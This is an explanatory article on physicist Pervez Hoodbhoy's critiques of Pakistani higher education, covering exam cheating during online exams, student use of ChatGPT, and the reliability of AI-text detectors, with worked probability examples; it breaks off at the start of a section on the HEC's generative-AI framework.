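# Pervez Hoodbhoy on ChatGPT, cheating and academic integrity in Pakistani education

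## Hoodbhoy and his criticism of Pakistani universities

Pervez Hoodbhoy is a Pakistani nuclear physicist who taught for more than four decades at Quaid-i-Azam University (QAU), a public university in Islamabad. Since the 2000s he has argued in print that Pakistan's universities fail their students. He mainly criticizes professors. This criticism is relevant to student cheating because professors set and mark students' work and supervise their exams.

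Hoodbhoy studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and joined QAU, then called Islamabad University, as a junior lecturer in 1973. He taught there until 2020, according to his byline in Dawn's *QAU — university or jail?* (2024), and was chairing the physics department by 2009. After reaching retirement age, he also taught in Lahore, first at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), a private university, and then at Forman Christian College. His time at LUMS ended in a dispute. Hoodbhoy said the university's leaders found his opinions unacceptable, as quoted in Physics Today's *In Islamic Pakistan, physicist and global citizen Pervez Hoodbhoy…* (2016). Atta-ur-Rahman, a chemist and former government minister whose policies Hoodbhoy has attacked for years, blamed Hoodbhoy's poor performance and productivity in The Express Tribune's *Quality research in Pakistani universities*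 (2013).

Besides teaching, Hoodbhoy has presented three Urdu television series on science and education. He also helped found the Eqbal Ahmad Centre for Public Education, a website whose tutorial videos include a teach-yourself course in special relativity. His best-known attacks on the universities appeared in his column for Dawn, an English-language Pakistani daily.

### How Pakistani universities examine students

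The Higher Education Commission (HEC) is the federal body that regulates Pakistan's universities. General Pervez Musharraf's government set it up in 2002 on the advice of a task force, as Qasmi recounts in *Pakistani Academia*. Times Higher Education reports that the HEC distributes public money to universities and monitors their standards. According to The News' *HEC reaffirms statutory mandate as sole authority for education standards* (2026), the HEC reminded the country's accreditation councils in March 2026 that it alone sets the national rules on qualifications, curriculum and faculty standards. Exams are marked by the universities rather than the HEC, and the teacher of each course decides most of the marks.

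A committee that the HEC appointed in 2003 recommended that universities move from annual exams to semesters by 2008. They made the change unevenly, and the HEC tried again to impose one pattern with its *HEC Draft Policy Guidelines for the Implementation of Uniform Semester Examination System* (2014). Under semesters, a student collects marks all term from quizzes, assignments, a midterm and a final. The guidelines give a range for each component, but universities do not all keep to it. Ziauddin University's current *Undergraduate Semester System Policy 2025* (2025), which covers degrees other than medicine and dentistry, and another university's current rules, SAUS's *Examination Rules & Criteria*, show how far practice varies.

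| Share of the course mark | HEC draft | Ziauddin University | SAUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quizzes and class tests | 5–10% | 20% | none |
| Assignments, presentations, practicals | 5–25% | 20% | 15% |
| Midterm exam | 20–25% | 20% | 30% |
| Sessional exam (a further test during term) | 10–15% | none | none |
| Final exam | 35–40% | 40% | 50% |
| Attendance | none | none | 5% |

Take-home assessment, meaning graded work done without supervision, falls in the second row. At SAUS, written assignments carry only 5 marks in 100 and presentations the other 10. Most of the grade therefore still comes from exams where staff watch students and control what they may use. Ziauddin University brings even its online students onto campus for midterms and finals. The big exception is the final-year thesis or project, which students write largely on their own, although at Ziauddin they must defend it in an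 oral exam.

The HEC guidelines recommend grading on a curve for classes of more than 20. The teacher compares each student with the class average rather than a fixed standard, so a student who cheats successfully can lower the grades of classmates who did not cheat. Ziauddin uses fixed percentages, so cheating does not lower honest students' grades in this way.

Most students take the public school-leaving exams, known as Matric and FSc. Hoodbhoy told an interviewer in Mirza (2020), *In conversation with Pervez Hoodbhoy*, that these exams reward memorisation, whereas the British O and A levels that richer families pay for reward problem solving. He says the habit of memorising continues at university. In *The QAU strike explained* (2017), he wrote that most QAU teachers work from notes they copied down as students, require rote memorisation and discourage questions. In Prospect's *Islamabad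 express*, he described passing a group of students outside his department who were chanting physics formulae softly together to cram for an exam.

These are one teacher's observations, mostly of one university, but others share the view. Dawn's *ChatGPT dilemma*, by a different writer, also complains of rote learning with little critical thinking. It notes that the authorities have responded to exam cheating with penalties and by forcing nearby photocopy shops to close.

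Closing a photocopy shop does not stop students from cheating with ChatGPT. The program, released by the American company OpenAI in November 2022, is a form of generative AI, which is software that produces new text, code or images in answer to a written request. A student can type in an essay question and have an essay in seconds. Software such as Turnitin compares a submission with a store of existing texts and marks the passages that match, but an essay written by ChatGPT usually has no original to match. A teacher may instead notice what The Express Tribune described, a pile of assignments that are eerily alike in content but phrased differently. Times Higher Education's *Is mass cheating the inevitable result of AI’s rise?* discusses a newer tool, Einstein AI, which offered to do a student's studying for them and was taken down only after a threat of legal action over the use of Einstein's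 name.

### The case against "so-called research"

Hoodbhoy set out his diagnosis at length in a journal article, *Pakistan's Higher Education System* (2009). Lecturers dictate notes, exams are "tests of memory", and many teachers commit academic fraud without punishment. Money had not helped. Spending on higher education rose from 3.9 billion rupees in 2001–02 to 33.7 billion in 2006–07, with marginal improvement at best. He therefore proposed to stop counting enrolled students and to count something he called genuine access:

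Genuine access = Q × enrolment

Q = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + w₄q₄ + w₅q₅

Here the five q's are scores for teachers, students, basic facilities, governance and ethics, and the general atmosphere of the campus. The w's are weights that add up to one, and Q runs from zero (a university that does not function) to one. If a university has 10,000 students and a Q of 0.3, it gives real access to the equivalent of 3,000. Hoodbhoy would include research in principle, but he left it out because he thought Pakistan's practice of counting papers and paying for them had made corruption worse, so the count no longer measured anything. He had no data to put into the formula and accepted that the weights would always be a matter of judgement.

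Hoodbhoy's best-known version of this criticism is "Pakistan's professor mafia", which Dawn published on 1 July 2017. Times Higher Education's *'Mafia' professors 'control Pakistan's corrupt research system'* (2017) reported it internationally within days. Hoodbhoy dates the damage to 2002, when the HEC tied university teachers' promotion, pay and perks to the number of papers they published. Teachers could then earn more by publishing almost anything, but not by teaching well. In the 1970s a full professorship required 12 papers and 15 to 20 years of experience, and many of his colleagues retired without reaching that rank. By 2017 it was no longer surprising for a student to publish 10 or 15 papers during a doctorate. He writes that senior professors use their research students as factory labour, stay out of each other's territory and sit on the committees that hire and fire. Honest younger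 staff become discouraged as weaker colleagues overtake them.

Hoodbhoy concludes that universities should shift their focus from "so-called research" back to teaching. He does not want the HEC to pay for good teaching instead of papers, because he expects sect, ethnicity and friendship to decide who counts as a good teacher. He would rather screen out the incompetent. Applicants for science posts could solve the problems at the end of standard international textbooks, or pass the exams of online courses from universities such as Stanford, with biometric identity checks and proper invigilation. He says that "local yardsticks must never be used".

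Readers can check little of this. The one specific case is a faculty at the International Islamic University that awarded five doctorates in quick succession, in subjects from finance to psychology, all under a supervisor who had held a doctorate for only five years. Hoodbhoy cites the scarcity of Pakistanis in the best American graduate schools and their poor scores on the entrance test as evidence that teaching has declined. But weak schools would produce the same result with or without the 2002 rule, and he had already conceded in the 2009 article that there was no "smoking gun" for a fall in student quality, only partial indicators.

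His estimates also tend to become more definite over time. In 2009 he wrote that nobody could say whether 20, 50 or 70 per cent of university teachers were incompetent until someone measured it. In the 2020 interview with Mirza he put the figure at 90 per cent of teachers at public universities, without citing any measurement. This is a reason for caution about the percentages he gives for cheating students.

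Few of those who replied in 2017 denied the problem. Dawn's *Some solutions to Pakistan's professor mafia* (2017) proposed keeping rewards for publication but counting only papers in reputable journals and at serious conferences. Razzaque and Ilyas (2017), in *The bright side of higher education*, agreed with Hoodbhoy's picture of most departments and thought that perhaps most Pakistani research was junk, but they objected to his remedy. They pointed out that most private universities already excuse their staff from research and teach no better for it, while the universities most popular with school-leavers and employers all support research to some degree.

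This is a good objection to the idea that less research would by itself improve teaching, though Razzaque and Ilyas call their evidence anecdotal, and popular universities can choose the best applicants. Hoodbhoy gave Mirza an example that supports the idea, saying that three or four private universities with little research output are better than the public ones. But he attributed the quality of their students to the O and A level system, which suggests that schooling explains at least part of the difference.

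A doctoral student at QAU, writing in the Daily Times in August 2017, thought "mafia" too strong a word and blamed workload. He said teachers had an average of 50 students each, compared with 10 to 15 in the United States. They had no teaching assistants, and at some institutions they did about ten rounds of marking a semester. He gave no source for the figure of 50, and it may be too high as a national average. The 2003–04 figures in Hoodbhoy's 2009 article work out at about 29 students per full-time teacher, including distance learners, which is still a real burden.

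Replying to an earlier column in 2013, Atta-ur-Rahman had flatly denied that HEC policy promoted plagiarism, calling the claim nonsense. He wrote that there had been a few stray cases, but that the HEC had since put copy-detection software into every university and had found no plagiarism among 14,000 international papers from 2011 and 2012. But in 2017 Hoodbhoy described factories that produce fakes resembling real research closely enough to escape detection. A worthless paper in new words passes a copying check, much as a chatbot's essay does, so a clean result is weak evidence that either is genuine work.

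### The strike at Quaid-i-Azam University

Hoodbhoy criticized his own colleagues in "A university self-destructs", which Dawn published on 31 March 2018. At the time, QAU's Academic Staff Association was on strike to demand the removal of the vice chancellor. The strikers had shut down the university's buses, and thousands of students could not get to class, according to Dawn's *10 days on, no academic activity in QAU* (2018).

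Hoodbhoy accused the association of greed. He wrote that in 30 or 40 years it had made every possible demand to increase teachers' wealth and power, but had made no proposal to improve teaching or end rote learning. Professors refused to teach the new four-year bachelor's programme and left it to poorly paid visiting teachers. He thought the central issue was a set of large salary increases that influential teachers had extracted from the administration. Auditors declared the payments illegal and the HEC refused to fund them, so the professors made the university pay, and student fees rose sharply.

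Hoodbhoy also described four departments, which he called W, X, Y and Z. In W, a professor arranged posts for his son and his student, although 90 people with doctorates had applied. X hired from one province and Y from one sect. In Z, a call from the security agencies blocked a promotion. Nobody can verify these stories without names, and the last involves state interference, not professors' greed.

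The association gave a different account at a press conference reported by ProPakistani. It said that an official inquiry had found against the vice chancellor in February 2017 and recommended his removal. It also complained that he had closed the linguistics department and overfilled the bachelor's programmes. The vice chancellor called the allegations baseless and said the campaign came from seven teachers to whom he had refused undeserved promotions. Overfilled classes and a closed department are academic grievances, so Hoodbhoy was too sweeping if he meant that the strikers had none. However, The Express Tribune's *Educational losses* reported that some QAU teachers objected to the boycott and hinted that colleagues had coerced them into it.

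Hoodbhoy was hardly neutral, since he knew the university from the inside and had old enemies there. Two decades earlier, he and a colleague had exposed a scheme for staff to profit from the sale of university land, and 200 employees marched on the physics department to threaten them, according to Times Higher Education's *Land sale leads to thuggery* (1997).

### Who would have to police cheating

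Both columns describe the people who would have to catch cheating students, though neither is about student cheating. A lecturer who suspects cheating on an assignment has to question the student, document the case and take it to a department or a dean. If Hoodbhoy is right about incentives, the lecturer gets nothing for this work but would be rewarded for spending the same hours on a paper. If he is right about the committees, the case then goes to people who may have got their own posts by fraud or favour and have little interest in seeing rules enforced. Some would enforce them anyway, since a professor who pads a list of publications can still keep order in an exam hall, and Hoodbhoy himself says that genuine academics remain.

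The HEC cannot easily step in either. When it receives a plagiarism complaint, it runs the text through Turnitin, has someone review it and, if there is a case, refers it back to the university, which has 90 days to deal with it. The commission explained this in a letter to Dawn, which counted 144 complaints to date, 121 of them resolved. Resolution can be slow when the accused is powerful. Retraction Watch found in *In reversal, former vice chancellor in Pakistan who was let off hook…* that an HEC committee recommended in July 2023 that everyone who wrote one plagiarised paper, including a former vice chancellor, be punished, and that the commission did nothing for more than two years.

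The workload argument leads to much the same conclusion without blaming anyone. A conscientious lecturer with several courses and no assistants cannot interview every student whose essay looks too good. For job applicants, Hoodbhoy proposed in 2017 taking the test out of local hands and invigilating it properly. The pandemic soon ended invigilation for students altogether, and in *Cheating on online exams* he wrote that almost every university student in the country cheats.

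## Hoodbhoy's argument about why students cheat

Hoodbhoy published the column in Dawn on 23 January 2021, when students were sitting exams at home in front of a laptop camera. He drew on emails from many students upset that their classmates were cheating, complaints from colleagues at various universities, and his own experience of teaching online. Based on these, he claimed that almost every student cheats, that honest students get worse grades as a result, that many teachers do not care because their pay stays the same, and that teachers cannot police an exam at home through a webcam.

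Together, the claims imply that a mark earned without supervision is poor evidence of what a student knows. Hoodbhoy makes a similar point when he complains that every student now has good grades but only a few learn. His estimate of how many students cheat is the easiest part of the argument to dispute, but the conclusion would hold even if the figure were much lower.

### How many students cheat

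Hoodbhoy immediately qualifies "almost every", writing that the actual figure may be 80 to 90 per cent but that it is hard to tell. He cites no survey. His evidence is also skewed towards reports of cheating, because students whose classmates didn't cheat have no reason to email a newspaper columnist about it. He could observe his own classes as a whole, but he gives no count for them. His evidence supports the claim that cheating was common at several universities, but not a specific percentage.

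Other reports also describe cheating as common. According to Times Higher Education's *Pakistan’s universities must do more to stop contract cheating*, students were either doing coursework or getting 24 hours to complete a traditional three-hour exam. Cheating "appears to have been rife", through essay mills (companies that write essays for a fee), tutoring websites or willing relatives. The Correspondent's *Collaborate, Cheat, Repeat* profiled a law graduate it called Shariq, who had cheated his way to a degree in the online exams.

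Students at several universities also protested when they learned that their exams would be in person after all, and Times Higher Education suggests that they may have wanted to keep the shortcuts. Some said they feared infection. The News' *On online classes and exams* dismissed the extra risk as negligible because restaurants and entertainment venues were operating as usual, but the students' fear could still have been sincere.

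Asking students directly gives better evidence than collecting complaints, and large shares of students have told researchers that they cheated in online exams. The percentage depends on what researchers ask. The figure of 80 to 90 per cent is believable if it includes everyone who has cheated at least once, from a student who messaged a friend about one problem to a student who bought the answers to every paper. Hoodbhoy does not offer the evidence needed to show that this many students cheat habitually.

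Other writers on cheating in Pakistan think it depends more on the student or the setting. Dawn's *Menace of cheating in exams* (2022), which is mostly about the public school-leaving exams, takes it as obvious that well-prepared students have no need to cheat. Azra Naseem wrote in the Daily Times in October 2023 that, in her experience, most students do not want to cheat if they have a supportive and safe place to learn. Neither article is a reply to Hoodbhoy, and he and Naseem disagree less than they seem to. He too reports that many students cheat reluctantly and would choose honesty if everyone else did.

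### What honest students lose

Hoodbhoy writes that "exercising virtue brings bad grades or even failure". This is easiest to see where the teacher grades on a curve. In an invented class of 25, the teacher gives an A to anyone at least 10 marks above the class average, a C to anyone at least 10 marks below it, and a B to everyone in between. Twenty students share answers, which brings each of their marks to 85, and five average students refuse.

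| Students in the invented class | Mark if nobody cheats | Grade | Mark if 20 cheat | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 strong students, who cheat | 80 | A | 85 | B |
| 10 average students, who cheat | 65 | B | 85 | B |
| 5 weak students, who cheat | 50 | C | 85 | B |
| 5 average students, who stay honest | 65 | B | 65 | C |

The class average rises from 65 to 81. The five honest students write the same exam as before and fall from a B to a C, while the weak students rise from a C to a B. The strong students lose their As, and would lose them even if they stayed honest, because the average would still be 80. A reluctant student who expects the others to cheat therefore has a good reason to join them, so nearly everyone in a class can end up cheating although most would rather not.

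If grades were based on fixed percentages, the five honest students would keep their B, though they would still look worse than their classmates to an employer. Hoodbhoy does not say which kind of grading he means. His word "failure" fits grading on a curve, or perhaps a teacher who reacts to suspiciously high marks by setting harder papers.

His conclusion would hold even if far fewer than 90 per cent of students cheated. If only the five weak students in the same class cheated, a fifth of the class, ten students would have marks of 80 or more, and the teacher could not tell from the marks which five had earned them. Mishaal Malik, a reader from Sargodha, made this point in a letter to Dawn in April 2021, complaining that online exams had blurred the distinction between bright and dull students.

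Some evidence points the other way. Chan and Ahn compared students' scores in supervised exams before the pandemic with the same students' scores in unsupervised online exams during lockdown. The scores correlated strongly, so they inferred that cheating was perhaps uncommon. Newton (2023), in *The validity of unproctored online exams is undermined by cheating*, replied that such exams are too insecure to be meaningful.

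The correlation does not show that cheating was rare. If all 25 students in the invented class cheated and each gained 15 marks, their scores would rise from 80, 65 and 50 to 95, 80 and 65, and the honest and dishonest marks would correlate perfectly. But a strong correlation counts against the pattern in the table, where cheating removes the difference between strong and weak students and the correlation is zero. Chan and Ahn's result is therefore strong evidence against the view that online marks are always worthless. Whether they were worthless in Pakistan depends on who cheated and how much each student gained, and a similar comparison of Pakistani students' marks could help to settle the question.

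### Thirty students and six sets of answers

Hoodbhoy explains why a teacher watching a class on Zoom misses much of the cheating. A student moves slightly out of the camera's view, copies the question into Google on the laptop or a hidden phone, and has an answer before they finish typing. A student at an engineering university in Karachi told him about commercial study sites such as Chegg, Quizlet, Course Hero and Brainly. Hoodbhoy tried some of them with physics and mathematics problems and got instant answers. The student said that classmates pool their money for one subscription and share the answers over WhatsApp.

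A conscientious teacher can write questions that Google cannot answer. One professor told Hoodbhoy that when she did this with a class of 30, no student got any question right, but all the wrong answers fell into six sets of near-identical answers. Hoodbhoy concludes that the students either sat in the same room or messaged each other during the exam. This would be collusion, which means sharing answers in work that each student should do alone.

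Matching wrong answers are better evidence of collusion than matching right ones. Students who all know the method will all reach the right answer, but there are usually many ways to go wrong. Suppose the exam had five questions, each with four equally tempting wrong answers, and every student worked alone and got everything wrong. The chance that two particular students would make the same five mistakes is

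(1/4)⁵ = 1/1,024

A class of 30 contains 435 pairs of students, so on average fewer than one pair would match by chance. If the class split into six groups of five, with identical answers within each group, 60 pairs would match, which is too many to attribute to luck.

However, some mistakes are more tempting than others. If the professor had taught a method badly or every student had memorised the same faulty notes, most of the class might make the same mistake independently. Suppose that on each of the five questions 80 per cent of students make one popular mistake and the rest divide evenly among the other three. About 52 pairs would then match without cheating, nearly as many as in the six groups. But the professor would see one large cluster instead of six, because about ten students would make all five popular mistakes and most of the others would differ from them on one or two questions.

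Answer websites are another possible cause. Students who have never spoken to each other could paste the same question into the same site and copy the same wrong answer, so the six sets of answers could have come from six sources. That would be cheating without collusion. If the exam had only one or two questions, the six sets may just reflect six natural ways to get them wrong. Hoodbhoy does not report how many questions there were, how the sets were distributed among the students, or whether the working matched as well as the answers. Collusion is the most likely explanation, especially if odd wording or slips in the working recurred, but one anonymous class is not enough to show how common it is.

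Students could not find the answers to the professor's questions on Google. But all 30 got every question wrong, so she could not tell from the results which of them had learned the most.

Overseas universities used automated proctoring services, which Hoodbhoy says block forbidden websites, verify the student's identity and location, and check for suspicious head and eye movements. He says that Pakistani universities did not use this software and doubts it would have helped them. Besides its cost, it requires a quiet room, a wide-angle webcam and a stable internet connection, which rules out rural areas and many city homes.

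Better equipment might not have stopped the cheating. A faculty member at a university in the Middle East told The News that cheating there was rampant, although the university already had an established online teaching system and both staff and students had better devices and connections. This is one person's report, and an online teaching system is not proctoring software, but it supports Hoodbhoy's view that exams at home are hard to secure and suggests that the problem was not limited to Pakistan.

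### Whether teachers care

Hoodbhoy says that many teachers do not care what their students do because they know their paychecks will not suffer, and that if a student is caught cheating, the teacher can always say it was the student's fault. This fits his earlier columns, which blamed professors for following the money. But teachers may be vigilant even if their pay does not reward it. The column itself describes a professor who wrote new questions and then compared 30 scripts closely enough to find the pattern, and the colleagues who complained to Hoodbhoy about cheating presumably cared too.

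Times Higher Education offers a kinder explanation, that academics in Pakistan had little experience of assessing students through coursework and little time to give feedback on it or check whether it was genuine. Overworked and indifferent lecturers would both let a dishonest essay through, so the cheating alone does not show which explanation is right. The remedy depends on the explanation, because a lecturer who lacks time needs smaller classes or assistants, while one who does not care would need some reward or penalty. Both kinds of lecturer probably exist, and Hoodbhoy does not estimate how common each is.

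Some teachers go beyond ignoring cheating and help with it. In public exams for school students, according to Dawn, invigilators are often "helpful" to candidates. People leak and sell question papers in advance, and helpers gather outside the hall to pass answers in, often by megaphone. Universities may run their own exams more strictly, but these practices are a reason not to assume that marks from an exam hall are sound. Hoodbhoy concedes that cheating was plentiful before the pandemic, so his argument is about how much worse it became when supervision stopped.

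### Bad morals or bad exams

Hoodbhoy thinks the deeper cause of cheating is an education system focused on high grades and not on learning. He writes that even a good teacher cannot make a student read books or take responsibility, because real learning is voluntary and largely a result of childhood training. He also says that students are "hyper religious and regular in prayer", yet almost all of them are perfectly comfortable with cheating.

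Hoodbhoy's description of students as perfectly comfortable with cheating is hard to reconcile with what he says earlier in the same column, that many are reluctant to cheat and do so because they would lose marks by being honest. The difference matters because reluctant students would stop if they believed their classmates had stopped, whereas comfortable ones would carry on until someone caught them. The emails he received are evidence of reluctance, at least among the students who wrote them. His only evidence of comfort is the cheating itself.

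Other Pakistani writers put more of the blame on the exams. Dawn reports that in Punjab, whoever sets a school-leaving exam must note the textbook page and paragraph that each question draws on. Graders then check that the answer reproduces the textbook. A smuggled page therefore works as well as a good memory, and perhaps better, because the answer is supposed to match the text. By contrast, some Western examiners set questions that students cannot answer from their notes, so they allow notes in the exam. The article adds that teachers there leave the room and trust students' honour. This makes the comparison less helpful, since Western students may cheat less because of the questions, the reliance on honour, or something else.

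Hussain and Zulqurnain Ul Haq (2022), in *Cheating the System*, also see cheating as a moral problem but spread the responsibility more widely. They describe exam boards with corrupt appointments, parents and peers who reinforce cheating, and a society indifferent to dishonesty. Students who grow up with this may well see little wrong in cheating, and it would be unreasonable to expect them to change before the boards do.

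Maham Saeed, a reader from Karachi, gave a different motive in *Students and AI*, a letter to Dawn. Saeed (2026) wrote that students use AI tools to cope, and that the tools supply explanations and examples that students do not always get in class. A desperate student may start by asking a chatbot to explain a problem, which is studying, and finish by handing in its answer as their own, which is cheating. Saeed's explanation fits Hoodbhoy's complaints about uninspiring lectures and about students whose English is too weak for them to use material on the internet, although Hoodbhoy was explaining why online learning failed, not why students cheat.

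### What Hoodbhoy would do

Hoodbhoy proposes one practical remedy, a one-on-one oral exam over Skype or Zoom. He calls it the only totally safe method, but admits that it is tedious for large classes and tests only a small part of what a student has learned. He knew of only a few university teachers who used it. Time is a serious obstacle. At 15 minutes per student, examining a class of 50 would take twelve and a half hours, and a lecturer with three such classes would spend about a working week on one round of exams.

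"Totally safe" is also too strong, because a camera that misses a hidden phone in a written exam can miss one in an oral exam. The advantage of an oral exam is that the teacher can ask a follow-up question and expect an answer at once, which makes it much harder for the student to look things up or wait for a friend's message.

His other proposals concern attitudes. He wants people to see cheating as "a white-collar crime" and the education system to create an "ethical community". He does not say what the penalty should be, who would impose it or how a university would build such a community. A penalty would also depend on catching cheaters, which he has just said teachers cannot do online. The oral exam follows better from his argument, because it would remove some of the opportunity to cheat and give students who are reluctant to cheat a reason to believe that their classmates were not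 getting away with it.

### Hoodbhoy on AI and education since 2023

"Cheating on online exams" appeared in 2021, almost two years before ChatGPT, but Hoodbhoy wrote that the instant answer services already used artificial intelligence and worked without human intervention. For essays, he said, students could pay more for services staffed by human writers.

Hoodbhoy spoke about AI and education in November 2024 at the School of Tomorrow conference in Karachi, which the private school group Beaconhouse organises. Dawn reported that the event was devoted to generative AI. According to The News' *AI, Faiz and the fight for our words*, another speaker, Jazib Zahir, argued that AI was "a game-changer at every level in education" and not only for the wealthy. Hoodbhoy disagreed. He did not expect AI to cause "any kind of significant change" in Pakistan's educational system, because that would require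 "a change in our social values".

The News quotes only these fragments, which do not mention cheating, so they do not show whether Hoodbhoy had revised his figure or his remedies. In 2022 he founded The Black Hole, a community space for science, art and culture in Islamabad, according to Islamabad Literature Festival's *Pervez Hoodbhoy*. Its later session on AI, in April 2025, does not show whether his views had changed either, because The Black Hole's *AI In Pakistan* (2025) lists the speaker as S. Abbas Raza, the founder of the online magazine 3 Quarks Daily.

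Hoodbhoy's remark in Karachi repeats part of his 2021 argument, that better technology will not make students learn if their society does not value learning. In 2021 he had complained that most students did not use the new ways to learn that recorded lectures and Google gave them. Zahir could reply that access matters too, since a free explanation helps a student with a poor teacher and no money for tuition more than it helps a student with a good teacher and money for tuition. But whatever AI does for learning, Hoodbhoy's account of the pandemic suggests that technology can change how much students cheat without any change in their values. He says students already saw little wrong with cheating when they took exams in halls, and they cheated far more once exams moved online.

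## Whether Pakistani universities can detect or prevent AI-written work

ChatGPT gives students answers faster than the study sites they used during the pandemic, and it also writes essays. Nobody knows how many Pakistani students use it to cheat. Researchers have mostly asked whether students use it at all, which doesn't measure cheating because students can also use it to study.

### How many students use AI

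Qamar, Butt and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the adoption and utilisation of ChatGPT in everyday academic practices*, surveyed 315 medical and dental students in Rawalpindi and Islamabad between 15 June and 31 July 2023, about seven months after ChatGPT's release. They found that 192 (61 per cent) had used it for their studies, mostly to work through cases and problems or to clarify a topic. The researchers sent the questionnaire to WhatsApp groups and gave printed copies to whoever was available, and 72 per cent of the replies came from first- and second-year students. The 61 per cent figure therefore can't be generalised to all medical students, and it is now more than three years old.

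The researchers concluded that ChatGPT improves academic performance, but they collected opinions rather than marks. Some of those opinions were guesses, since 270 students said they gained knowledge from ChatGPT but only 192 had used it for their studies.

Muhammad Abid Malik interviewed eight Pakistani university teachers for the Voyage Journal of Educational Studies. All believed that people at universities used ChatGPT quite often despite restrictions, though only four had used it themselves. Five opposed letting students use it for academic work, and three wanted universities to allow it officially. Eight teachers are too small a sample to generalize from.

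Newer surveys also do not establish how much students cheat. Sabir and Malik (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Tools Usage on University Students' Academic Integrity*, surveyed 200 postgraduate education students at the University of the Punjab, who used ChatGPT, DeepSeek and other tools for writing and research. Students who used AI more scored higher on both performance and academic integrity. This is some evidence that most AI use was not cheating, though students who see nothing wrong with using AI may simply rate themselves as honest. Alghazo, Fatima and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring ChatGPT’s Role in Higher Education*, found that Pakistani students considered ChatGPT useful but worried that relying on it too much would weaken their thinking and encourage dishonesty.

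In British surveys, many more students report using AI than report cheating with it. In *New HEPI and Kortext Report* (2026), Stephenson and Armstrong found that 94 per cent of 1,054 undergraduates used generative AI to support assessed work. Times Higher Education's *Majority of students deny using AI when forbidden, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of more than 6,000 students. Of those who used AI for their degree, 67 per cent said they would not use it in an assessment if told not to. Only 5.2 per cent of habitual users admitted to breaking such a rule always or most of the time.

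Students may not admit to all their AI use, though. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) cites research on a philosophy course in which a fifth of students relied heavily on chatbots for all their written work, and more than half of those who showed clear signs of using AI denied it. A Pakistani survey that asked students directly about cheating would probably underestimate it too.

Zohan Ali, a ninth-grade pupil, told Tahir (2026), in *The AI tutor in pocket*, that he asks a chatbot to explain physics derivations line by line. He also admitted being tempted to use it for quick answers when several homework assignments are due the next morning.

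### How teachers catch it

Taha Kehar, who teaches media to undergraduates, described an early case in Synergyzer's *ChatGPT in Pakistan*. He asked his students to read a newspaper editorial and pick out the words that showed the writer's attitude. Students in separate corners of the classroom gave practically identical answers. Kehar investigated and found that one student had typed a faulty prompt into ChatGPT and shared the result with the others over WhatsApp.

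Kehar noticed because the students shared a single answer. Similarly, the professor who spoke to Hoodbhoy noticed six sets of matching wrong answers. If each student had written a separate prompt, the answers would probably have differed more and Kehar would have had less evidence. The students were in a classroom at the time, so having students work in class does not prevent AI use unless they give up their phones.

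Most suspicious essays have no near-identical copy to compare them with. Ismat Abbas, a reader from Karachi, wrote in Dawn's *AI's challenge and dilemma of faculty* (2026) that teachers can easily tell when a first-year student did not write an essay, for example from American English sentences in a Pakistani context. This is weak evidence, because a student could pick up American English from films or a spellchecker. In *Worrying inroads in academia* (2026), Syed Javed Nazir, who has taught writing at LUMS for some 15 years, says a teacher can be certain only when a weak student suddenly produces something brilliant, and that a short conversation with the student then reveals a lot. Comparing an essay with the student's earlier work is a better method than looking for American English, but it misses students who have used AI since their first assignment.

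Many teachers turn to an AI detector, which is software that estimates whether generative AI wrote a text. According to Iqbal (2026), in *Ethical and Responsible use of Generative AI in Pakistan’s Higher Education Institutions*, which summarises a roundtable in June 2026, detectors rely on perplexity. This is a measure of how predictable a text is:

Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Each p is the probability that a language model gives to the next word, based on the words before it, and n is the number of words. If the model gives every word a probability of 1 in 10, the perplexity is 10, and if it gives every word 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. Chatbots tend to choose likely words, so low perplexity suggests machine writing. But people writing in a second language also tend to use common words and standard phrases, so their own work can have low perplexity too.

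*When AI enters the classroom* (Hassan, 2026) describes a 2023 test in which Stanford researchers ran seven AI detectors on 91 essays written by non-native speakers for TOEFL, an English exam. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged about 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written, but they were much more accurate on essays by American eighth-graders. Hassan rightly says that the result applies to the tools of that time and not to every detector now. It is still a good reason for caution in Pakistan, where many students write academic English as an additional language.

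Detectors can also flag students for help that their teacher allowed. *Complementary AI in higher education*, a review, cites a study in which detectors routinely flagged work whose writers had used ChatGPT only to check their grammar. Students who want to cheat can use "humanising" software, which rewrites machine text to look human. A detector may therefore be more likely to flag an honest student who used AI to check their grammar than one who submitted a disguised AI essay.

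### What a flag is worth

Suppose a lecturer checks a class of 100 with a detector that catches 80 per cent of machine-written work and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest work. Those rates are far better than the 2023 average.

| | If 80 students used AI | If 10 students used AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI users flagged | 64 | 8 |
| AI users missed | 16 | 2 |
| Honest students flagged | 1 | 4 or 5 |
| Chance that a flagged student used AI | 98% | 64% |

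A flag from the same software is strong evidence in the first class but weak evidence in the second. If the lecturer punished every flagged student in the second class, more than a third of those punished would be innocent. If the detector wrongly flagged 61 per cent of honest work, as in the Stanford test, it would flag about 55 honest students in that class along with the 8 AI users.

To judge how likely it is that a flagged student used AI, a disciplinary committee therefore needs to know how common AI use is in the class. Pakistani universities have not measured this. A committee that assumes nearly everyone cheats will treat flags as almost conclusive, and will punish many innocent students if that assumption is wrong.

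Small error rates also add up over a degree. If an honest student submits 40 assignments and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87 per cent. The errors are probably not independent, though, and fall repeatedly on students whose style looks predictable, so a second flag from the same detector does little to confirm the first.

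Ismat Abbas describes how students argue when a detection website rates their work as 100 per cent AI-generated. They insist that the work is their own and say that free websites are inaccurate and can flag anything. The teacher then has to deal with endless emails. The students' point about the software is reasonable, but they could still be guilty.

Hassan would settle such cases with evidence the student can respond to, such as drafts, a conversation about the work or an explanation of the sources. This could help a lot. Suppose the lecturer talks to every flagged student, and 90 per cent of AI users but only 10 per cent of honest students cannot explain their essays. In the class with 10 users, the lecturer would talk to 12 or 13 students, and there would be about a 94 per cent chance that a student who could not explain their essay had used AI. But in the class with 80 users, the lecturer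 would have to talk to 65 students, so the detector would save little time where cheating is most common.

Universities could also measure a detector's false positive rate for their own students by running it on essays submitted before ChatGPT existed, since nearly every flag would be a mistake.

### The HEC's rules

In July 2023, the HEC asked a committee of experts to draft national rules. Version 3.3 of the *Framework on Use of Generative AI (GenAI) Tools in Higher Education Institutes*, dated 13 February 2024, covers students and staff at all public and private universities.

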